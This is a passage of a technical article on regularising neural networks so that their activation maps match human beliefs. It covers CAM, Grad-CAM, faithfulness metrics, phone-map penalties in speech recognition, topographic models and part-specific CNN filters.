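# Training neural networks with penalties on their activation maps so that they match human beliefs

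## Activation maps, and how a belief becomes part of the training loss

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on a set of examples. The usual loss depends only on the answers, so two networks can reach the same loss in different ways. One image classifier may recognise cows by their shape and another by the grass under them. Both have the same loss if every cow in the training images stands on grass and no other animal does.

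A person who knows how a network should reach its answers can put that belief into the loss. A network's activation maps show where in an image its internal units respond, and training can penalise any difference between those maps and the ones the person thinks the network should have. Researchers have tried this with speech recognisers, X-ray classifiers and language models. They tend to want better answers and a network that people can understand, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for the other.

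### Layers, filters and activation maps

Each layer of a network computes new numbers from those of the layer before it. In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input, which suits images badly. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), a lecture from Stanford's course on computer vision, uses the example of a picture of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. A fully connected layer stretches the picture into a list of 3,072 numbers and multiplies the list by a table of weights. None of the outputs corresponds to a particular part of the picture, such as the top left.

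A convolutional layer keeps the picture's layout because it applies the same small block of weights, called a filter, at every position. In the lecture's example, a filter covers a patch of 5 by 5 pixels in all three colours. The layer multiplies the filter's 75 weights by the 75 values under them, then adds up the products and a constant. The result is high where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The layer then moves the filter by one pixel and repeats the calculation. There are 28 positions in each direction (32 − 5 + 1), so the results form a 28 by 28 grid, called the filter's activation map. The number in the map's top left corner comes from the top left patch of the picture. Six filters give six maps, and the next layer takes them all as input. Between layers, the network usually applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

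Filters in the early layers tend to detect edges and colour contrasts, while deeper ones respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters. A cell in a deep map also depends on a larger patch of the original picture, called its receptive field. Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. Li and colleagues write that transformers, a design from language processing, have since taken over. The definitions below come from the convolutional period.

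### Class activation maps, Grad-CAM and input gradients

A single activation map shows where a filter responds, but it has no connection yet with any particular answer. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, supplied one for networks that end in a certain way. After the last convolutional layer, such a network averages each activation map down to one number, a step with the name global average pooling, and computes the score of each class as a weighted sum of those averages. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of the $k$-th activation map at row $i$ and column $j$, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that links map $k$ to class $c$. The class activation map (CAM) for class $c$ is

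$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

If we leave out a constant factor and the bias term, the class score is $S^c = \sum_k w^c_k \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$. Swapping the order of the two sums gives $S^c = \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} = \sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}$. The cells of the map add up to the score, so each cell is the contribution of one place in the image. For a photograph of a domed building, the CAM for "dome" covers the round upper part and the CAM for "palace" covers the flat part below. The maps are coarse, about 14 by 14 cells, and Zhou and colleagues enlarge them to the size of the image for display. They also had to replace the final layers of existing networks, which in most cases lowered classification performance by one or two percentage points.

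Grad-CAM removes the need for special final layers. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, obtain the weights from gradients, that is, from how much the class score $y^c$ would change if each activation changed slightly:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad G^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big),$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells in the map. The ReLU drops places that count against the class. On a network with global average pooling, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, apart from a constant factor and the dropped negative values. Selvaraju and colleagues apply it to the last convolutional layers, which they expect to offer the best compromise between meaningful features and spatial detail.

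*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) defines an input gradient as the derivative of the network's output with respect to each input value. It therefore has the same shape as the input and doesn't involve any internal layer's map. Suppose a photograph shows a cat beside a dog. The activation map of a filter for fur is high on both animals, whichever class is being explained. The CAM or Grad-CAM for "cat" is high on the cat. The input gradient marks the pixels where a small change would alter the output most, which are not quite the same as the pixels that produced it. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with an output that grows with $x_1 + x_2$ until it reaches 1 and then stays there. Beyond that point the gradient is zero, although both inputs clearly matter.

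These maps can expose a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine, and its test accuracy was only 82%. Grad-CAM showed high values on faces and hairstyles, which helped predict the label because 78% of the doctors in the search results were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, and the retrained network reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set. When better data isn't available, the alternative is to change the loss.

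### The general loss

Nearly every method of this kind fits one formula:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \, D\big(M_\theta(x),\, T(x)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, and $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss for wrong answers. $M_\theta(x)$ is the map the network produces for image $x$, $T(x)$ is the target pattern, the map $x$ should have according to the belief, and $D$ measures the mismatch between the two. The added part is a regularisation term, and the regularisation weight λ sets how much it counts. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020) write the loss in this form in *Interpretations are Useful* for any differentiable explanation, including maps.

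People often know too little to specify a full target pattern. Ross, who penalises input gradients, considered requiring large values in relevant areas but chose to require small values in irrelevant ones, partly because he couldn't know in advance how large the relevant values should be. Activation maps raise the same difficulty. A radiologist can be sure that a corner of an X-ray is irrelevant without knowing whether the activation on the lung should be 2 or 20. The belief is then a mask $m$, a grid with ones on the irrelevant cells and zeros elsewhere, and the mismatch is $D = \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\,|M_{ij}|$. The target is zero on the irrelevant cells, and the other cells are unconstrained.

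Setting λ takes some trial and error. Ross advises choosing it so that the two terms have similar orders of magnitude. If λ is near zero, the belief has no effect, and if it is very large, the network can lower the total loss by emptying its maps, even if it then answers badly.

The choice of map also affects how much computation and memory training needs. Activation maps and CAMs come from the ordinary computation of an answer, so standard training software can handle a penalty on them without extra work. An input gradient is already a derivative, so gradient descent has to differentiate a second time. Rieger and colleagues report that this more than doubles the memory needed, even for the simplest gradient-based methods. A Grad-CAM penalty has the same problem if training also differentiates through the weights $\alpha^c_k$, but only for the part of the network above the chosen layer.

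### Three ways to state a belief

The most direct way to express a belief is to annotate each image, for instance by having a doctor outline the relevant region. Rieger and colleagues think this may suit medical imaging, where data are scarce and experts know how to reach a diagnosis, but they warn that it can be very expensive. Not every image needs an annotation, because, as Ross points out, the penalty is zero for an image with an empty mask. He also expects human masks to be imprecise, which is one reason he prefers a soft penalty to deleting the marked pixels.

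Applying one rule to all images takes less work than marking each image by hand. Rieger and colleagues used skin photographs in which about half of the benign cases, and none of the cancers, include a brightly coloured patch. A program divided each photograph into segments and marked those whose colour differed substantially from typical (Caucasian) skin. The researchers then measured how much the marked segments contributed to the network's output, using a score instead of an activation map, and penalised any contribution. On test images without patches, the penalty produced a small gain in AUC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes (1 is perfect), from 0.87 to 0.89. Leaving the photographs with patches out of the training set gave 0.88.

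A belief can also describe a general property of the maps rather than a specific location. For example, the belief that maps should be smooth means that neighbouring cells should have similar values, so the penalty adds up the differences between neighbours. Ross considers a general preference for simple explanations, which is equivalent to a mask of ones everywhere. In one experiment, Rieger and colleagues set the target importance of single pixels to zero so that a classifier of coloured digits had to rely on combinations of pixels, and therefore on shape.

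The formula includes no check that the belief is true, whichever way a person states it. Rieger and colleagues compare the belief to a class label, because if either is wrong, the trained network will be wrong too.

### A worked example

Take a map of three rows and three columns, and a mask that marks the bottom right cell as irrelevant:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&4&1\\0&0&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad m=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

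The absolute-value penalty is 3, the value of the one marked cell. With λ = 0.1, it adds 0.3 to the loss, so a task loss of 0.5 gives a total loss of 0.8.

Gradient descent changes each quantity in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to the slope. The penalty's slope at the marked cell is 0.1 however small the cell's value becomes. If training could adjust the cell directly, with a step size of 1 and no effect from the task loss, its value would fall from 3 to 2.9 to 2.8 and reach zero after thirty steps. A squared penalty, by contrast, has a slope of 0.6 at a value of 3 and 0.2 at a value of 1, so it acts strongly on large activations and hardly at all on small ones, and the cell's value approaches zero more and more slowly.

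Lowering the penalty can raise the task loss. Suppose the corner cell holds a spurious signal that helps the task a little, so that each unit of activation removed raises the task loss by 0.05. Emptying the cell then raises the task loss by 0.15 but lowers the penalty by 0.3. The total falls from 0.8 to 0.65, so gradient descent empties the cell. If each unit removed raises the task loss by 0.2 instead, emptying the cell would raise the total to 1.1, so the cell keeps its activation. Each unit of activation adds λ to the total loss, and the network keeps a spurious signal when removing a unit of it would raise the task loss by more than λ.

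Training adjusts the filter's weights, not individual cells, and the same filter produces all nine cells. Weakening the whole filter would remove the activation in the corner but also lower the 4 in the centre, which the task may need. To remove the first and keep the second, training has to make the filter sensitive to some difference between the two patches of the image. The person wants this change so that the filter responds to the lung and no longer to the printed letter.

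The network can also lower the penalty, and bring the map closer to the target pattern, while depending on the corner as much as before. For example, it can halve all the activations in this layer and double the next layer's weights on them. With ReLU between the layers, the network's outputs stay exactly the same, but the penalty drops from 3 to 1.5. This does not lower a penalty on a CAM, because the doubled output weights cancel the halved activations. Information from the corner can also pass through another filter that the penalty does not cover, or through neighbouring cells whose receptive fields include the corner.

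A smoothness penalty on the same map would instead fall mostly on the peak in the centre, which the mask does not penalise. The squared differences between horizontal and vertical neighbours add up to 61, and the differences between the peak and its neighbours account for 43 of that.

### Alignment and faithfulness

Alignment is how closely a map matches the regions or concepts that people consider relevant. Faithfulness is how accurately it shows what the network's output depends on. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, explain the difference with a photograph of a car on a road. If a classifier predicts "car" because of the road, a faithful map has high values on the road, so it will score poorly against a human outline of the car even though it correctly shows what the classifier used.

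The usual measure of alignment is intersection over union (IoU). To compute it, we take the region of the map above some threshold and divide its overlap with the human region by the total area the two regions cover. Suppose a person considers five cells relevant: the centre of the example and its four direct neighbours. Zhou and colleagues set their threshold at 20% of the map's maximum, which here gives a threshold of 0.8. Five cells of the map exceed it, and four of them lie in the human region. Together the regions cover six cells, so the IoU is 4/6, or 0.67. After training has emptied the corner, it is 4/5, or 0.80. With a threshold of 2, the same two maps would have IoUs of 0.17 and 0.20, so IoU values from papers with different thresholds are hard to compare.

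The deletion test measures faithfulness by intervening on the image. As Petsiuk and colleagues define it, the test removes pixels, starting with those the map ranks most important, and plots the network's confidence in its answer against the share of pixels removed. If the map ranks the pixels well, confidence falls sharply early on and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with the classifier ResNet50, Grad-CAM scored 0.123 on deletion and 0.677 on insertion. RISE, the method Petsiuk and colleagues propose, builds a map by hiding random parts of the image and recording the output. It scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion.

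Both tests give the network images unlike those it was trained on, and the results depend on how pixels are removed. Petsiuk and colleagues give the hypothetical case of an oval region restored on a plain background, which a classifier may take for a balloon. Starting from a blurred image reduces this problem, and they chose it for the insertion test because it gave every method a higher score. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary one (plain black in its experiments) and favours maps that spread over a wide area. The paper's own method does best on deletion, but the argument is sound regardless. Another remedy, which Zhang and colleagues credit to Hooker and colleagues, is to retrain the network on images with the pixels missing and measure how much worse it performs.

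Petsiuk and colleagues compared several maps of one network, but training with a penalty changes both the network and its maps. The same method, RISE, scores 0.727 on insertion with ResNet50 and 0.666 with VGG16, an older and weaker classifier. A better score after training with a penalty may therefore come from a more confident network rather than a more faithful map.

The worked example shows how one property can improve while the other gets worse. Suppose the network still depends on the corner through another filter. Emptying the cell raised the IoU from 0.67 to 0.80, but the map now ranks the corner among the least important places. The deletion test therefore removes the decisive pixels near the end, which worsens the deletion score.

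### Four separate results

Zhang and colleagues cite Doshi-Velez and Kim's distinction between tests of whether explanations help with a real task, tests in which people judge explanations, and numerical stand-ins that need no people. IoU and the deletion and insertion tests are stand-ins. Selvaraju and colleagues also ran experiments with people, including one in which they showed 43 online workers maps for photographs of two objects and asked which object each map was about. The workers were right 61% of the time with a sharpened version of Grad-CAM and 44% of the time with guided backpropagation, an older method based on input gradients. The researchers see a tension between faithfulness and ease of understanding, since a completely faithful account of a network would be the whole network, which nobody can read.

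A penalty on activation maps can improve a network's accuracy, the alignment of its maps, their faithfulness, or a person's understanding of the network, and these are separate results. Better alignment is the least surprising, because the penalty trains for it directly. For each of the following cases, we need to know whether anyone measured the other three and which of them improved.

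## Speech recognition: arranging hidden units as a map of speech sounds

The units in a fully connected layer have no spatial layout, unlike those in a convolutional layer, which follow the layout of the input image. Their order is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with all their weights doesn't change the function the network computes. Plotted as an image, the layer's activations look like random speckle.

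Tan, Sim and Gales (2015), in *Improving the interpretability of deep neural networks with stimulated learning*, tried to order the units in the hidden layers of speech recognisers during training. Wu, Gales and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Interpretability and Regularisation in Deep Learning*, generalised the idea into a method called activation regularisation. Phones are the single sounds of speech, such as the vowel in "father", which speech engineers write as "aa". The idea is based on the belief that units that respond to the same phone should sit together, and that phones that sound alike should have neighbouring regions.

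Each recogniser contains a network with five hidden layers of 1,024 units each. In the Wall Street Journal experiments, the network receives 468 numbers that describe a short stretch of sound and outputs probabilities for about 3,000 classes, each representing part of a phone in a particular context. Other software then combines these probabilities with a language model to find the most likely words.

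### From a list of units to a penalty

The first of the method's four steps is to place the 1,024 units of each hidden layer on a 32-by-32 grid. The units can be placed in any order, because their order has no meaning before training.

The next step transforms the activations. One option is to divide each activation by the sum over the layer, which turns the grid into a probability distribution. Another is to apply a filter that subtracts the average of the eight neighbours from each activation. In the previous section's three-by-three example, the centre cell is 4 and its neighbours add up to 6, so the filter gives 4 − 6/8 = 3.25. Where a cell and its neighbours all have the same activation, the filter gives zero.

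The third step sets the target pattern. Wu and colleagues average the acoustic features of each of 46 English phones and place the averages on a plane with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together when it reduces many dimensions to two. They scale the result to a unit square and lay it over the grid. If $s_{ij}$ is the position of the unit in row $i$ and column $j$, and $s_p$ the position of the current phone, the target is a Gaussian bump around that phone:

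$$g_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert s_{ij}-s_p\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_{m,n}\exp\left(-\lVert s_{mn}-s_p\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\right)}.$$

The target therefore changes with the phone that the speaker is pronouncing. Nobody has to mark the phones by hand, because an older type of recogniser aligns the training transcripts with the sound. The bumps are so wide that, at the best setting (σ² = 0.1), about 322 of the 1,024 units lie within one standard deviation of a phone's position, unless the phone is near the edge. Different phones therefore share units. If the phones were spread evenly over the square, an average unit would be within that distance of about eleven of them.

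Finally, a mismatch function compares the transformed activations $\tilde h_{ij}$ with the target. Wu and colleagues consider three:

$$D_{\text{SE}} = \sum_{i,j}(\tilde h_{ij}-g_{ij})^2,\qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{i,j} g_{ij}\log\frac{g_{ij}}{\tilde h_{ij}},\qquad D_{\cos} = -\frac{\sum_{i,j}\tilde h_{ij}\,g_{ij}}{\lVert\tilde h\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}.$$

Squared error works well only if the activations and the target have similar ranges. KL divergence compares them as probability distributions, which removes this problem but rules out negative activations. The cosine compares only the directions of the activation and target patterns, so it works with any kind of unit. The training loss is the usual loss plus λ times the average mismatch over all time steps and hidden layers, where λ is the regularisation weight.

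The experiments compare three versions. The KL and cosine versions both use the phone target. The smoothness version applies the neighbour filter and penalises the squared result, so its target is zero everywhere. It makes adjacent units behave alike but uses no information about phones.

### Why the outgoing weights belong in the penalty

As in the worked example, a network can reduce a penalty on raw activations without changing its output by shrinking the activations and enlarging the next layer's weights to compensate. If training shrinks a unit's activation from 2 to 0.02 and raises its one outgoing weight from 0.5 to 50, the unit still contributes 1 to the next layer, but an absolute-value penalty falls by a factor of 100 and a squared penalty by a factor of 10,000. Most of these experiments use sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, and these allow the trade only approximately.

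Dividing by the sum of the layer's activations cancels a change of scale that affects all units equally, but not one that affects a single unit. For example, two units might each have an activation of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1, with one in the current phone's region and the other far outside it. Each then has half of the total activity. If the outside unit's activation falls to 0.01 and its outgoing weight rises to 100, the phone's region has 99% of the activity and the map looks right, but the next layer receives the same input as before.

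Wu and colleagues close the loophole with what they call the normalised activation, which they take from Tan and colleagues' earlier work. It multiplies each activation by the size of the unit's outgoing weights:

$$\tilde h_{ij} = h_{ij}\,\beta_{ij},\qquad \beta_{ij}=\sqrt{\sum_k w_{k,ij}^2},$$

where $w_{k,ij}$ is the weight from the unit at position $(i,j)$ to unit $k$ of the next layer. The unit in the first example now has a value of 1 before and after the change, and the two units in the second example keep half of the activity each. The correction isn't complete, because $\beta$ measures only how large the weights are. Two active units whose contributions cancel each other in the next layer both count in full.

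On the Wall Street Journal development data, the KL penalty lowered the error from 10.0% to 9.9% with raw activations and to 9.7% with normalised ones. Most of the gain came from normalising the activations, which makes them a closer measure of a unit's influence.

### Word error rates

The word error rate counts the words a recogniser gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, as a percentage of the words actually spoken. Wu and colleagues tested on read newspaper text (the Wall Street Journal), on telephone conversations in eight languages from a US research programme called Babel, and on American broadcast news. Their baseline has an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. These are the results for networks of sigmoid units before any further tuning:

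| Test data | L2 baseline | KL | Cosine | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, development | 10.0 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| Wall Street Journal, evaluation | 10.2 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Javanese telephone speech | 58.2 | 57.2 | 57.9 | 57.9 |
| Broadcast News, development | 12.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 |
| Broadcast News, evaluation | 10.7 | 10.3 | 10.6 | 10.7 |

The KL version does best or ties for best in every row, and its relative advantage is largest on Broadcast News, where it makes about 4 to 5% fewer errors. The advantage remains after a second round of training with a loss that counts errors over whole utterances. There, the penalty lowers the error rate from 56.5% to 55.8% on Javanese and from 10.1% to 9.8% on the Broadcast News evaluation data. In all eight Babel languages, a combination of four recognisers had an error rate 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points lower when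 two of the four had the KL penalty. The combination also got better at finding keywords. The maps for these languages, including Javanese, show letters instead of phones, because the researchers generated the pronunciation dictionaries from spelling.

Some of the differences are too small to mean much. The paper gives one figure per system, with no spread over repeated runs, and the researchers chose λ on the same development data reported in the table. The evaluation rows are a fairer test, and the Wall Street Journal gain there is 0.2 points. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off units during training, also reached 10.0% on that set. In the paper's table, the KL version equals dropout there and the other two versions do marginally worse, although Wu and colleagues write that their methods slightly outperformed it.

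A larger grid of 45 by 45 units lowered the error further in the four hardest Babel languages, by 0.2 to 0.8 points. It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the penalty, since the paper doesn't compare the larger grid with an ordinary network of the same size.

Too large a λ makes the recogniser worse, and the best value differed between tasks. With σ² = 0.1 on the Wall Street Journal development data, the error was 9.9% at λ = 0.1, 9.7% at 0.2, 10.1% at 0.3 and 10.6% at 0.5, against 10.0% without the penalty. In *Stimulated Deep Neural Network for Speech Recognition*, an earlier paper on the KL version, Wu, Karanasou and colleagues (2016) found that 0.05, the lowest value they tried, worked best for Broadcast News. It cut the error from 12.7% to 11.9%, while 0.2 cut it only to 12.6%. For Javanese the best value was 0.15, and 0.2 was slightly worse than no penalty.

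On held-out Wall Street Journal speech, Wu and colleagues found that the activation maps kept getting closer to their target, as measured by KL divergence, as λ increased, even after the task loss had started to rise. Anyone who chose λ by looking at the maps would therefore pick a value that harms the recogniser.

### Whether knowledge of phones explains the gain

The cosine version isn't clearly better than the smoothness version, although only the cosine version has the phone target. As a rough test of the belief, this suggests that knowledge about phones isn't what helps. The paper has twelve pairs of results for the two versions, counting the networks with other kinds of units and the second round of training. The cosine version has the lower error in five, the smoothness version in four, and they tie in three. The only gap above 0.1 points is 10.5% against 10.8%, with ReLU units on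 the Wall Street Journal development data. On the evaluation data both score 10.8%.

The smoothness penalty came from a Microsoft system described in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016). Its designers were inspired by the auditory cortex, where neighbouring neurons tend to be active together, and had no map of phones in mind. They treated each layer's activations as an image and penalised roughness, and they report that errors fell by 5 to 10% in relative terms. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 2 to 5% reduction from the KL version, because they used different data and their networks were LSTMs, which process sound as a sequence. But a gain of this size clearly doesn't require a belief about phones.

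The KL version beats both others on Javanese and Broadcast News. It has the same target as the cosine version, so the target alone can't explain its lead. The KL penalty may work better because it grows without limit when a unit near the phone's position approaches zero, while the cosine term can never exceed 1. This may keep more units in use. Or perhaps the phone target does help, by giving every hidden layer direct information about the current phone, and the cosine penalty is too weak to have this effect.

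Two experiments that Wu and colleagues don't report would help show whether the map itself causes the gain. One would train the KL version with the phones at shuffled positions on the grid. If the error stayed the same, it wouldn't matter that similar phones are neighbours. The other would drop the grid and attach a small phone classifier to each hidden layer. If that worked as well, the gain would come from the extra labels rather than the map.

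### Pictures of activations, and a test with new speakers

The paper's evidence for interpretability is visual. One figure shows the activations in the third hidden layer of four networks at a single moment of the vowel "aa". In the ordinary network they show no order. In the KL and cosine networks they are higher around the position of "aa", and in the smoothness network they form patches in no particular place. A video shows the same for a whole sentence.

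These pictures and the falling KL divergence on held-out speech are evidence of alignment, which the penalty trains for. They don't show that the recogniser relies on the region around "aa" to recognise "aa". One could test this by switching off the units there and checking whether the recogniser then fails on "aa" more often than on distant phones. Another useful experiment would measure whether engineers can diagnose recognition errors faster with the map. The paper includes neither experiment.

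The 2016 paper contains one test that depended on the layout. Recognisers often adapt to a new speaker by multiplying each hidden unit's output by a factor learned from that speaker's voice. Five layers of 1,024 units require 5,120 factors, and the test utterances last only about eleven seconds on average. Wu and colleagues therefore added a penalty that keeps the adapted outputs of neighbouring units similar. The penalty can help only if neighbours on the grid do similar things.

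In the network with the phone map, ordinary adaptation lowered the error on the Broadcast News development data from 11.9% to 11.6%, and adaptation with the neighbour penalty lowered it to 11.4%. In the ordinary network, ordinary adaptation lowered the error from 12.7% to 12.4%, but adaptation with the neighbour penalty raised it to 12.8%. The pattern was the same on the evaluation data, with smaller differences. These results are better evidence than the pictures, because the neighbour penalty would not have helped if the units' positions had no relation to their behaviour, as in the ordinary network. They support the claim that neighbouring units behave alike, but not that a given region stands for a given phone, since a network trained with only the smoothness penalty might show the same benefit.

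### Newer models with units on a sheet

Researchers who compare neural networks with the brain also use topographic models, which place units on a two-dimensional grid and encourage neighbours to be similar, usually without specifying what each unit should respond to. Recent topographic language models build on earlier topographic models of vision, not on the speech work, but their constraints on the units resemble the smoothness version more than the phone map.

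Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, trained a small language model with 784 units per layer on a grid of 28 by 28. Their penalty for a layer is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-\mathrm{corr}(\mathbf r,\mathbf d)\big),$$

where $\mathbf r$ lists how strongly the activations of each pair of units correlate and $\mathbf d$ lists the inverse of the distance between them. The penalty is low when close pairs correlate strongly and distant pairs weakly. In an early form, the network could satisfy it by copying one spatial pattern from layer to layer, so the researchers gave every layer its own random arrangement of units.

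After training, units that respond more strongly to verbs and units that respond more strongly to nouns formed separate clusters. Moran's I, a measure of spatial clustering that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.48, compared with 0.11 for the same model without the penalty. The score on BLiMP, a test of grammatical knowledge, fell from 0.76 to 0.71, while the score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, rose from 0.65 to 0.68.

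Rathi and colleagues describe the clusters as semantically interpretable, based on maps that colour each unit by its preference. Their own comparisons give reason for caution about such maps. When they blurred the activations to imitate a brain scanner, Moran's I for the ordinary model rose from 0.11 to 0.60. They also examined the model in *Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025), which gets its layout from local connections instead of a penalty. Its verb–noun map scored 0.66 without any blurring, although only about 11% of its units had a statistically significant preference, so a map can evidently look orderly when most of its units don't reliably distinguish the two categories.

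In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Murty (2025) penalise weights instead of activations. They lay out each layer's units on a sheet, blur the units' incoming weights across it, and reward similarity between the original and the blurred sheet. They measure similarity by the cosine, so shrinking all the weights doesn't lower the penalty. The accuracy of image classifiers fell by about 3% in one comparison, where an older topographic method lost 6%, and by 25% at the strongest setting. Removing small weights harmed these networks less than ordinary networks. Deb and colleagues conclude that topography improves interpretability, but they measured only accuracy, compressibility and resemblance to brain data.

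Al-Tahan, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Topographic constraints shape brain-like component structure in auditory models*, apply the same penalty to auditory networks and compare the result with human auditory cortex. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that neighbouring units in its model's audio encoder tend to prefer similar sound frequencies, although no one had specified a target position for any frequency. This order is only local and lacks the human brain's single progression from low to high frequencies. A person therefore still has to probe the units to learn where each frequency is represented, whereas the position of each phone in Wu and colleagues' networks is known in advance.

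Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) measured interpretability directly in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*. They trained image classifiers on 100 classes with a penalty on the squared differences between neighbouring units' weights. Unlike the cosine-based penalty in TopoNets, this penalty also falls if all the weights shrink. They scored each unit's selectivity from 0, for a unit that responds equally to all classes, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one. The average was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with it, so single units became no easier to label.

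Groups of units gave a different result. For each of 20 classes, the researchers took the 16 units that responded most strongly, copied their activations from an image of that class into the network's computation for another image, and measured how much the output changed. Without the penalty, these units had 1.68 times the effect of 16 random ones. With the strongest penalty, they had 2.79 times the effect, and accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%. This suggests that the penalty makes the network rely more on a few units for each class. The speech papers did not include this kind of intervention.

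It is doubtful that the layout explains the effect. Ranka and colleagues chose the 16 units by their activations, not their positions, and the units were scattered over most of the sheet. With the strongest penalty, they were on average 9.9 grid steps apart, against 10.6 for random units. With a penalty one tenth as strong, their effect had already risen to 2.27 times that of random units, but the distance between them had hardly changed from that in the ordinary network. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the paper's very small p-values suggest, because the researchers calculated them as if 60 combinations of class and training run were independent. When they compared the averages of the three training runs instead, the p-value was 0.082.

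## Image filters that each respond to one object part

*Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2018) proposes that each filter in a high convolutional layer should respond to one part of one object category, at one place in each image. This belief applies to each filter separately, whereas topographic penalties arrange units relative to one another. In an ordinary network, a single filter may respond to both the head and the legs of a cat, so a high value in its activation map has no clear meaning.

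The belief doesn't specify which part a filter should respond to. Training uses only class labels, with no outlines of heads or legs, so the part each filter responds to emerges during training and a person identifies it afterwards. The part may not have a name, like the area where the torso meets the tail. The researchers assume that a pattern that recurs at several places on one animal is probably a texture, not a part.

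### Position templates

The part can appear anywhere in the image, so one fixed target pattern won't do. For a map of $n$ by $n$ cells, Zhang and colleagues define $n^2$ positive templates, one for each cell $\mu$ where the part might be. The template for $\mu$ has the values

$$t_{ij}=\tau\cdot\max\left(1-\beta\,\frac{d_{ij}}{n},\,-1\right),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from cell $(i,j)$ to $\mu$, $\tau$ is a small positive constant, and $\beta$ is 4. The values are highest at $\mu$ and fall with distance until they reach $-\tau$. A negative template, with $-\tau$ in every cell, represents images that don't contain the part.

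The match between a map $x$ and a template $T$ is the sum of their products, $s(x,T)=\sum_{i,j}x_{ij}t_{ij}$. Take τ = 1 for simplicity. Here is the template for the centre of a three-by-three map, followed by a concentrated map $C$ and a scattered map $S$ with the same total activation:

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-\tfrac13&-1\\-\tfrac13&1&-\tfrac13\\-1&-\tfrac13&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&5&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad S=\begin{pmatrix}3&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

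The centre template gives $C$ a score of 5 − 1/3, or 4.67. Map $S$ could come from a filter that responds to both a head and a foot. Its highest scores come from the templates for its two peaks. Each gives 3 − 3 = 0, because the matching peak adds 3 and the other peak subtracts 3.

### The loss and its two entropies

The researchers convert the scores into probabilities, $p(x|T)=\exp(s(x,T))/Z_T$, where $Z_T$ is the sum of $\exp(s)$ over the filter's maps for all training images. The loss for a filter is the negative mutual information between its maps $X$ and the set of templates $\mathbf T$:

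$$L_f=\sum_{x,\,T}p(T)\,p(x|T)\,\big[\log p(x)-\log p(x|T)\big].$$

The mutual information is high if each map makes it clear which template it fits. With the paper's settings, all $n^2+1$ templates have the same prior probability. The loss then splits into three terms:

$$L_f=-H(\mathbf T)+H(\mathbf T'|X)+\sum_x p(\mathbf T^+,x)\,H(\mathbf T^+|X=x).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the first term is constant. The middle term is the uncertainty about whether a map fits the negative template or any of the positive ones, that is, whether the image belongs to the filter's category. The last term is the uncertainty about the part's position.

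The two example maps differ sharply in the position term. If we treat $Z_T$ as equal for all positions, the centre template has a probability of 99% given $C$, and the entropy is 0.07 bits. Given $S$, the two corner templates each have a probability of 48%, and the entropy is 1.29 bits.

To illustrate the category term, suppose a filter's map has a single peak of 6 on nine images of cats, once in each cell, and is zero on nine images of dogs. A zero map scores zero on every template, so its fit to each one depends on the normaliser $Z_T$. This is about 9 for the negative template, because maps with a strong peak add almost nothing to it, and about 413 for each positive template. A zero map therefore fits the negative template with a probability of 84%. The uncertainty about the category, averaged over the maps, is 0.08 bits. If the filter has the same peaks on the dogs, the uncertainty is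 0.47 bits, the same as before seeing any map.

In practice, training uses one template per image. Zhang and colleagues assign each filter to the category whose images activate it most. For images in that category, the loss uses the template centered on the highest cell of the filter's activation map, so training raises activations near that cell and lowers those farther away. For all other images, the loss uses the negative template, so training lowers all activations.

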